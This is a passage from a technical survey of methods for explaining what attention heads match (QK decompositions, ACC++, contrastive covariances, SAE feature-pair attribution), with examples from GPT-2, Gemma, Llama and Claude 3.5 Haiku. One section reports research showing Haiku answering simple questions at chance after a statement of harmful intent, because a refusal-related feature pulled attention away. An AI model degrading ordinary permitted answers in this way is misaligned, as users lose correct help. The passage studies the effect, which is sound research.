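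This works best if the features a head matches are perpendicular. Suppose a head matches feature $f$ with itself and feature $g$ with itself, so that $W_{QK} = f f^T + g g^T$, where $f$ and $g$ are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.6. The singular directions are then $f+g$ and $f-g$, scaled to length one, with singular values 1.6 and 0.4. With $f$ at the query position, the scores split like this:

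| At the key position | Term along $f+g$ | Term along $f-g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| $g$ | 1.28 | −0.08 | 1.20 |

Neither direction is a feature. The larger term makes up 94% of the matching score but is the same for both keys, so only the smaller term makes the score higher for $f$ than for $g$. If $f$ and $g$ were perpendicular, the two singular values would be equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would give an equally valid decomposition.

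A singular value's size is also a poor guide to importance, because it depends only on the weights and not on how often or how strongly real text activates a direction. Choosing pieces separately for each text partly avoids this problem, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the larger term cancels in the softmax.

### Relative attention

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the causes of attention by comparing keys. Given a head that attends from one position to another, they seek the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

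Softmax makes this hard to solve because it isn't linear. Franco and Crovella, in their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replace it with relative attention, the score of one key minus the average score of the others. With $n$ available keys,

$$\Delta_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m \ne j} s_{im} .$$

Any amount that all the scores share cancels out. In the example with $f$ and $g$, the relative attention to $f$ is 0.16, all from the small term.

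Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into singular pieces, and each piece splits into the contributions of earlier components. Franco and Crovella first take the smallest set of singular pieces that adds up to the total relative attention. They then take the smallest set of components whose contributions within the subspace spanned by those pieces add up to the same total.

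Its connection to the real attention weight goes in one direction only. The average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average, which gives

$$A_{ij} \le \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta_{ij}}} .$$

If the relative attention $\Delta_{ij}$ is zero or negative, the weight is at most $1/n$, the share each key would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Removing enough components to bring $\Delta_{ij}$ down to zero therefore guarantees that the head no longer gives that key more than an even share.

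When all the other keys have the same score, the two sides of the inequality are equal and relative attention determines the weight exactly. Relative attention is still a fair substitute for the weight when the other scores are similar, but it is misleading when one of them is much higher than the rest, as often happens with a resting position. Suppose a key scores 2, the first token scores 5 and eight other tokens score 0. Relative attention to the key is 1.44, which suggests that the key gets more than an even share of attention, but its actual weight is 0.045, less than half of an even share.

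With this method, Franco and Crovella again found small subspaces whose contents affected the model's performance, and circuits that matched reference circuits about as well as circuits from existing methods did. They also found signals that produce attention sinks. On the indirect-object task, they report such signals at key positions in GPT-2 and at query positions in Gemma-2 2B.

### Tracing the attention weight directly

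In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present ACC++, which goes back to using the real softmax. They found that with the linear substitute, the circuits had included components that the attention didn't depend on.

ACC++ also chooses components and directions together. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one singular direction. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components, counting the embedding as one, and 64 directions, so there are about 7,500 candidates on each side. If candidate $a$ adds $g_{am}$ to the score of key $m$, summing $g_{am}$ over the candidates gives the exact score of each key.

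To rank the candidates, Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients. They scale the whole row of scores from zero up to its real size and add up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way:

$$I_a = \int_0^1 A_{ij}(t)\,\Big(g_{aj} - \sum_m A_{im}(t)\, g_{am}\Big)\,dt , \qquad A_i(t) = \mathrm{softmax}(t\, s_i) .$$

The bracket is the candidate's contribution to the chosen key minus its attention-weighted average contribution to all keys. The values $I_a$ add up to $A_{ij} - 1/n$, the amount by which the attention weight exceeds an even share.

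Integrated gradients avoid the saturation problem described earlier. In the example with two contributions of 5, where the ordinary gradient was almost zero, they assign 0.333 to each.

The method then removes candidates in order of rank until the attention weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task the threshold is $2.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of available keys, so with 15 keys the method stops once the weight is below 0.17. On the key side it removes a candidate from every key position at once, because the softmax normalises over all the keys together. The procedure is greedy and never updates the ranking, so it may not find the smallest set.

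These are the average sizes of the resulting circuits for three tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a range of years with a later year.

| Task | Model | Nodes: 2025 method | Nodes: ACC++ | Connections: 2025 method | Connections: ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
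| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

Most signals in the smaller circuits use only one singular direction, yet these circuits agree with the reference circuits about as well as the larger ones do. On the indirect-object task, changing the selected signals affected performance much more than changing randomly chosen ones. The removal test alone shows only that a signal was needed for one head's attention, not whether that attention mattered to the answer.

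#### One matrix for every position

Gemma and Pythia use rotary position encoding, which gives a head a different QK matrix for each offset. ACC++ moves the rotation into the vectors instead. Let $q_i$ and $k_j$ be the query and key after adding biases and rotating, and let $W_Q^{+}$ and $W_K^{+}$ be the pseudo-inverses of the weight matrices. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, then $W_Q W_Q^{+} = \mathrm{Id}$ and $W_K W_K^{+} = \mathrm{Id}$, so (apart from the usual scaling)

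$$s_{ij} = q_i^T k_j = (W_Q^{+} q_i)^T\; W_{QK}\; (W_K^{+} k_j) .$$

Each head then needs only one singular value decomposition. This also avoids the extra coordinate that the 2024 method used for biases, since that coordinate's arbitrary size affects the singular components. In a rotary model, however, each singular direction now corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each position, so two signals with the same index can have different contents.

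#### What the signals represent

Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal after seeing the pairs of tokens that activated it most. They then tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell such pairs from random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion is lenient because the judge only has to do reliably better on strong examples than on random ones. For the median signal in Gemma, 42% of the pairs the judge accepted were random.

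The descriptions are most useful for comparing prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" described as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", so mover head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". If the correct name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the same mover head responds to more general signs of parallel structure. Pythia's circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence. A circuit averaged over many templates can therefore combine mechanisms that never operate together.

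In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components but often used different signals. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages (their difference had a correlation of 0.88 with genetic distance), though four languages give only six pairs.

### Contrasting matching and non-matching keys

Singular vectors come from the weights, and the analyst has to work out afterwards what they mean. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a variable they already have in mind and look for the subspace that carries it. For a query $q$, they choose one key $k^{+}$ that matches it in this variable and another key $k^{-}$ that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. They average over many such triples to get a matrix of size $d_{head}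 \times d_{head}$:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^T\big] .$$

The diagonal entries of $q k^T$ sum to $q^T k$, so the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ sum to the average score advantage of a matching key, before the usual scaling.

Their toy task shows why the difference isolates one variable. Let the input at the query position be $G_1 z_1 + G_2 z_2$ and the input at each key position $F_1 z_1' + F_2 z_2'$, where the $z$'s are the hidden variables and the other matrices are fixed. The key inputs also contain a label that the head has to retrieve. If the variables are independent and average to zero, the terms that mix them vanish. The terms for $z_2$ are the same in both averages and cancel. Ignoring noise, and assuming that the keys don't encode the label, this leaves

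$$\Delta C = W_Q\, G_1 \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 z_1^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 (z_1^{-})^T\big] \Big) F_1^T\, W_K^T ,$$

where $z_1^{-}$ is a value that doesn't match. If $z_1$ consists of three random signs, the bracket is $8/7$ times the identity matrix, so $\Delta C$ has rank 3 as long as the other matrices preserve it.

In practice, noise makes every singular value at least slightly positive. Lee and colleagues therefore count how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the sum of all the squares. The corresponding left singular vectors span the variable's subspace in the queries, and the right singular vectors span its subspace in the keys.

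They trained single heads of dimension 8 or 16 on two hidden variables. The method recovered the rank of both variables whenever the head had more dimensions than the two needed in total. To test the subspaces, they swapped the corresponding coordinates between the correct key and another key. Swapping the coordinates for both variables moved all the attention to the other key, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it.

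When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them cleanly. Even with enough dimensions, the head often matched the independent coordinates of a variable separately, so what Lee and colleagues had defined as one variable worked as several in the head.

The 99% count also depends partly on how the weights are written down. Replacing $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-T} W_K$ leaves every score unchanged but turns $\Delta C$ into $S\,\Delta C\,S^{-1}$. This preserves the exact rank but not the singular values. For example, with $S = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$,

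$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both matrices have rank 2, but the 99% rule gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Rotary encoding restricts $S$ but still leaves some freedom in choosing it. The singular values of $W_{QK}$ don't depend on $S$.

#### Categories and binding in language models

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They first looked at heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. For each category, they contrasted the keys of items in the category with the keys of items outside it. In Llama, the matrices for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries all had rank 1. Swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention between categories, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping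 coordinates in a random subspace did. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads must also use other information.

The second case was binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together. Lee and colleagues used prompts that listed which box each of nine objects was in, followed by a question about the box of one object. A head can find the answer by the object's place in the order (the second object goes with the second box) or by the object's identity. They isolated order by always asking about the same object while shuffling the order, and contrasting the correct box with the others. They isolated identity by changing only the object in the question, and contrasting the original object's box with its replacement's.

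In the nine selected Llama heads, the order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity subspace rank 9 or 10. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. A variable with nine or ten dimensions would be hard to recognise from individual singular vectors of $W_{QK}$, even if those vectors spanned the right subspace.

With these subspaces, Lee and colleagues could also split individual scores. They projected the query onto the order subspace, projected what was left onto the identity subspace, and kept the remainder:

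$$q = q_{order} + q_{identity} + q_{rest} , \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(q_{order} + q_{identity} + q_{rest})^T\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} .$$

The three parts add up exactly to the attention score, but if the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards order because that projection comes first. In one example, the split showed order favouring one wrong box and identity favouring another, partial mistakes that could be easy to miss in the attention pattern.

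The method finds only the features the analyst chooses to contrast. If fruits in the prompts tended to have shorter names than the other items, a subspace for name length would look like part of the category. The remainder $q_{rest}$ shows how much of a score the chosen contrasts leave unexplained, but it doesn't show which contrast to try next.

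## Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

With the contrastive method, an analyst has to guess which variable a head matches. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers thousands of candidates in advance. If we write the vectors at the query and key positions in terms of the SAE's features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

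### Multiplying out the score

An SAE trained on the residual stream gives

$$x_i = b + \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + e_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $e_i$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. With $e_i$ included, the equation is exact. Substituting it for both vectors in $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ gives

$$\begin{aligned} s_{ij} = {} & \sum_a \sum_c f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c + \sum_a f_a(x_i)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, b \\ & + \sum_c f_c(x_j)\; b^T W_{QK}\, d_c + b^T W_{QK}\, b + \varepsilon_{ij} , \end{aligned}$$

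$$\varepsilon_{ij} = e_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + (x_i - e_i)^T W_{QK}\, e_j .$$

The double sum contains the feature pairs. The next sum pairs query features with the constant at the key position. This sum and $b^T W_{QK}\, b$ are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax if we ignore normalisation and rotary encoding. The sum over $c$ does not cancel, and it gives some keys higher scores whatever the query is. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, contains everything that involves an SAE error.

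Only active features contribute, so 50 active features at each position give 2,500 pairs, however large the dictionary is. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest terms. If the model normalises the residual stream first, they apply a linearised version of that step to the feature directions. In a rotary model, the matrix for the relevant offset replaces $W_{QK}$.

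### A small table

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two pairs of features that contributed to the attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". The table below uses their features, but all the numbers are invented. Each entry is the product of the two features' strengths (in brackets in the headings) and $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c$.

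| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" (1.5) | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

The four pairs add up to 5.3. If the terms with constants and errors contribute another 0.7, the score is 6.0.

A row sum is a query feature's total contribution across the listed key features. Removing the "Mary" feature from the query would lower the score by 3.2, and removing "token after 'Mary'" from the key would lower it by 3.3. Removing both would lower it by only 3.5, because the entry of 3.0 is counted in both the row sum and the column sum.

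The table also shows that $W_{QK}$ has more than one singular piece. With only one, every table would have rank 1, and the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two. Here the products are 5.4 and 0.06. Kamath and colleagues saw the same structure in Haiku, where the cross terms were weak, so these heads match at least two things independently. The researchers call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. For instance, the constant on the query side also interacted with general name features at the key position, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

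Each table breaks down one score, but attention depends on how that score compares with others. Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Rose, whose key has the aunt-or-uncle feature at the same strength but doesn't follow "Mary". With the same constants and errors, her score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.7. The score for "Sue" is 3.3 higher, and the whole difference comes from the left column. The entry of 1.8 is the second largest in the table for "Sue", but it doesn't affect this difference, because both scores include it. Subtracting tables works for two keys, but in a long text we would first have to know which keys to compare.

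### Induction on names

The tracing methods did not explain why Haiku's heads attend to "Sally" after the second "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues computed QK attributions for the heads with the largest head loadings. Two kinds of key-side features raised the score, one active on names in general and the other on names of aunts and uncles.

For "Sally" to have the second kind of feature, information about "Aunt" must first reach it. A small set of other heads moves this information, turning an "Aunt" feature at one position into a "last token was Aunt" feature at the next. These heads' attention scores came mostly from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads seem to rely on content, unlike the previous-token head in Gemma 7B, which works by position alone. But content can't be enough, because in a text with several titled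 names, each name has to attend to its own title. Kamath and colleagues did not study how position contributes.

The researchers tested this account by scaling down the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their keys. The heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, which is good evidence that the features matter for attention. But the experiment had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because of self-repair, so a table for any one head covers a small part of the behaviour.

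A similar test worked on a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku completes with "grand" (large). Reducing features for "opposite" on the query side made the model predict French synonyms of "small" instead. Reducing features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

### Choosing an answer

Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. An attribution graph shows that the model copied the letter from the question. QK attribution shows that the heads responsible attend to option B because its tokens carry a "correct answer" feature. This key-side feature interacts with a query-side feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacts with the constant on the query side, so the heads favour correct answers even outside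 multiple-choice questions.

Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added it to option A or C. These interventions changed the model's answer. The researchers then tried to find out how the model computes the feature. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the end of the war and to features on the relevant words in the question, but SAE errors obscured the inputs from other positions. The table can give only a number for such errors, not a description, so this part of the computation remained unexplained.

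*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* raises a more general objection. If the options come before the question, the causal mask stops their tokens from receiving information from the question, so the model can't mark the correct option there. The post reports tests of Llama 3 models on three combinations of model and task, all with at least 90% accuracy whether the options came before or after the question. In each combination, the heads that supplied 80% of the direct effect on the answer were nearly identical for the two orders. If the same heads work without a "correct answer" feature on the options, that feature can't be the only mechanism.

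This doesn't contradict the experiments on Haiku, where the question came first and changing the feature changed the answer. The same heads could match different features in the two orders, and the post acknowledges that a list of heads can't rule this out. Most models also did slightly worse when the question came last, as we would expect if the feature helps when it is available.

#### Pairs that lower the score

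Feature pairs can also keep a head from attending to the right answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, but the heads often attended to the wrong one. The main cause seemed to be a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side, which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Goel and colleagues compared this feature's interactions with key features to those of 1,000 random pairs in the same head. Its interaction with a "harm detection" feature was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for the random pairs, so the head attends less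 to tokens that the model represents as harmful. Its interaction with "correct answer" was negligible, so the head doesn't attend less to an option because it is correct.

Weakening "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, and so did weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. On the key side, weakening "harm detection" on the correct option did not reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Strengthening it lowers the wrong option's score, which raises the correct option's attention weight. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features may represent harm, so weakening one isn't enough. They also found that SAE errors interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they had not characterised. They present all of these findings as preliminary.

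### Heads that check whether things fit

Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of heads attended from the color to "banana". Concordance heads attended when the two fit together and discordance heads when they didn't. The signs of the feature pairs explain the difference:

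| Query feature | Key feature | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | raises score | lowers score |
| Red | Banana | lowers score | raises score |
| Numbers 5 apart | 5 | raises score | lowers score |
| Numbers 5 apart | 6 | lowers score | raises score |

The last two rows come from the questions "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?", where the same heads attended from "23" to the second number. The model represented 23 as part of a sequence with steps of five, and the heads checked whether the second number fit. Again, the model did not seem to compute the sum first.

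The OV matrices then turn the match into an answer. Concordance heads contribute to the feature for plausible properties mentioned earlier, which leads to "Yes", and discordance heads contribute to the feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the question about yellow and changed only the queries of these heads, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to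 reject it.

The weights give some independent support, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. This is compatible with O'Desky's theorem because the theorem is that the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$, not $W_{QK}$ itself, has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of properties these heads can check.

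### From one example to a whole head

These explanations each start from one prompt, but a head may behave differently on other texts. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine attention heads in Haiku across a large body of text, with QK attributions available for any pair of tokens.

#### Induction on sounds

In a poem, one head attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The standard test for induction heads would miss this, because "gleam" had not occurred before. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

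The head therefore differs from an ordinary induction head only in what it matches. Other heads matched words with their translations or antonyms, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers tended to match exact tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. To represent a match on sounds, a token table would need a separate entry for every pair of rhyming words.

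#### Answer selection

Luger and colleagues also returned to one of the heads that pick out correct answers. The texts that activated it most included ones where the model had to classify sentiment or keep track of two speakers in a dialogue, but no multiple-choice questions. The head always copied content from the position it attended to. The key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark.

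The head used different features in each situation, so it might have one general function or many similar ones. To find out which, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" direction by $W_K$ and looked for other features that $W_K$ maps close to the result. The closest features marked relevant content in other contexts, even though these directions were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The same was true on the query side.

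This suggests a single function, but Yao and colleagues showed that rewriting the weights can change the angle between two keys without changing any attention score. Comparing the scores that two key features receive across many queries would avoid this problem. Luger and colleagues lean towards a single function but are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test on the rest.

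Another head, which joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776, showed the risk of relying on a few examples. Its attributions suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

#### Same-set suppression

A third head attended mostly between places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test the idea that the head avoids members of the same set, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

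They then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average of each. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. Rewriting the weights leaves the dot product of each query and key unchanged, so it can change the size of an individual query-key cosine but not its sign.

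The near-zero value shows that the head singles out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the country's own cities, not by matching foreign cities in particular. Softmax then gives the attention to the foreign city, whose score was not lowered.

On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" in an unrelated phrase, and the tokens alone did not reveal why. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query position and a Zambian feature at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features at "a", which the later head read through K-composition.

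When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. This supports the idea of suppression within a set, but it doesn't fully explain the original 0.87. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27, so something about Ivory Coast made the attention unusually strong. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places.

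### Scoring pairs from the weights alone

QK attribution needs a text because it multiplies each pair's score by the strengths of its two features. Without the strengths, the score $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so we can compute it for every pair without running the model. The result is a QK table with features in place of tokens. Friedman and colleagues used such scores to find rules in GPT-2 small. For the output feature that responds to "If … then", the key "If" scored highest with the query "then" (0.132), followed by "Then" (0.089) and "you" (0.088).

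Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed the table for every head in the layer after each SAE, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1-8B. To include competition, they applied softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate key. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention went to ten key features. A key hub is a feature that receives an average of more than 25% from the ten queries that attend to it most. These are the average shares across layers:

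| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.54% | 2.90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.82% | 6.15% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.75% | 0.85% |

Liu and Deng checked these labels by removing features on texts that strongly activated them. For comparison, they removed other features that were active at the same position and had directions of similar length. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention pattern more than the comparison did in 93% to 100% of cases, and the typical effect was at least 43 times as large. For key hubs, the typical effect was 9 to 37 times as large, although the attention they received from later positions typically changed by less than 0.003. The tests show that the labelled features influence the right head, but not whether a query specialist attends to the particular key features that the table predicts.

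The percentages are hard to compare between models. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features and Gemma 2 9B's has 16,384, so twice as many features compete in Llama's simulated softmax. A larger dictionary may also split one direction into several features. If it replaces $d$ with $0.5\,d$ and $0.5\,d$, each half gets half the score, and neither may pass the threshold even though the head works as before. The simulation also puts every feature at a separate position, which no real text does. The formula leaves out rotary encoding, so for these models it describes only the case where the query and key are at the same position.

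Normalisation adds another approximation, because Liu and Deng normalise each feature direction separately, while the model normalises the whole vector. In Gemma 2 9B, their method changed the ranking of features little compared with no normalisation, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. Liu and Deng did not compare it with normalisation on real text.

### Training a dictionary on the attention pattern

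Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give two reasons why the largest entries in a table of weights may not be the most important. First, the table doesn't show how strongly features are active. A pair with an entry of 0.2 contributes 5 to the score if both features have strength 5. Second, some features never occur in the same text, or never in the right order. Such a pair contributes nothing, however large its entry, and a model might even save space by giving the two features similar directions.

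They also saw a problem with ordinary SAEs. An SAE tries to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including information that the layer's heads don't use. Even variation in the scores is often irrelevant, because softmax turns all low scores into weights close to zero. Their method therefore trains the dictionaries on the attention pattern itself:

1. Train one dictionary for queries and one for keys. Both read the normalised residual stream, and each produces its vectors for all the heads in the layer. The training penalises differences between the resulting attention patterns and the real ones, and also penalises feature activity.
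2. For each head $h$, compute the dot product $M^h_{ac}$ between what query feature $a$ adds to the query and what key feature $c$ adds to the key.
3. Give each entry a multiplier $m^h_{ac}$ that starts at 1, and train the multipliers to keep the attention patterns accurate while as many of them as possible go to zero.

Apart from a bias term, the score after the last step is

$$s^h_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_c f^Q_a(x_i)\; m^h_{ac}\, M^h_{ac}\; f^K_c(x_j) ,$$

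where $f^Q_a$ and $f^K_c$ are the strengths in the two dictionaries. Unlike QK attribution, this doesn't add up to the original score. In exchange, it gives one list of pairs for all texts.

For each of three layers of GPT-2 small, Wynroe and Sharkey trained a query dictionary and a key dictionary of 2,400 features each. With 12 heads, there are about 69 million possible entries per layer, of which the method kept between 25,000 and 51,000. Much of this reduction came from features that had stopped activating, which made up 80% to 95% of both dictionaries. In layer 10 (counting from zero), 270 query features and 466 key features remained. Wynroe and Sharkey report that the method removed 80% to 90% of the pairs among features still in use.

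Replacing the real attention patterns with the reconstructed ones recovered almost all the prediction accuracy that the model lost without the patterns. This is a fairly easy test, because removing a layer's patterns does less harm than removing other parts of the model.

The indirect-object circuit provided a check against known results. The same pair of features contributed most to the attention to names in both mover head 10.0 and negative mover head 10.7. Head 10.0 promotes the name it attends to and head 10.7 suppresses it, so their main difference must lie in their OV matrices. Another query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also matched the key feature for names. Head 10.0 attended to names more strongly with some of these query features than with others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that GPT-2 may have so many mover heads because each specialises in different reasons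 for attending to a name.

Another query feature was active on a large share of all tokens and seemed meaningless on its own. But one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the token that marks the start of a text. The query feature therefore seems to send several heads to their resting position. This would mean that the model can represent when a head should be idle, and that resting isn't just a default that biases create.

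Many other features and pairs remained unintelligible, and Wynroe and Sharkey believe that better training would improve the dictionaries. Dictionary size may be a harder problem, because the method has to start from every possible pair, so dictionaries ten times as large would produce a hundred times as many entries. Each pair has a separate entry for each head, so the finished list also shows which pairs affect only one head and which affect several. This could be a starting point for studying behaviours that heads share.

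## Computations spread over several heads, or sharing one

Nearly every method so far treats the attention head as the unit to explain. But the architecture defines the heads, and nothing in training requires each one to have exactly one function. A head may carry out several unrelated behaviours, or only part of a behaviour that is spread over several heads.

### One head with several behaviours

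The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that joins the two tokens of a year also does other things. Researchers had first studied it as a line-width head, which helps the model work out how many characters the current line has. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's behaviour across ordinary text, three behaviours accounted for most of what they saw:

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
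| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Newlines | newline | previous newline |

Tokens that look different may produce similar vectors inside a head. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote the most, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. The same analysis of the answer-selection head from the previous section gave one continuous cloud. Clusters only hint at separate computations, though, because behaviours can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score.

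Other heads also seem to perform several functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also complete acronyms and copy tokens.

### Why a head differs from a neuron

A neuron writes its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. If it responds with strength 3 to both academic citations and Korean text, it writes the same vector in both cases, and later layers can distinguish the two only through the outputs of other neurons. This is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units.

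An attention head can write in many directions. Suppose a head has the OV matrix

$$W_{OV} = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T ,$$

where $v_1$ responds to the first token of a year, $v_2$ responds to the first part of a split word, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular. A later component that reads along $u_1$ gets only the information about years, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can have several unrelated behaviours without superposition, while a neuron can't. They don't know which situation applies to the line-width head.

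They propose testing directly whether a head combines separate behaviours by finding weights for several new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking that together these heads reproduce the original head's output. Splitting the matrices is easy, but softmax complicates the test. Suppose a query has ten keys. One matches for the first behaviour and another for the second, each with a score of 5, and the other eight score 0. In the original head, the two matches compete and get a weight of 0.49 each. In separate heads, each match gets 0.94, so the new heads together write almost twice as much. The split works better if the behaviours rarely occur at the same query position, as with years and newlines. Each new head also needs a resting position to attend to when its behaviour isn't required.

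### One behaviour across several heads

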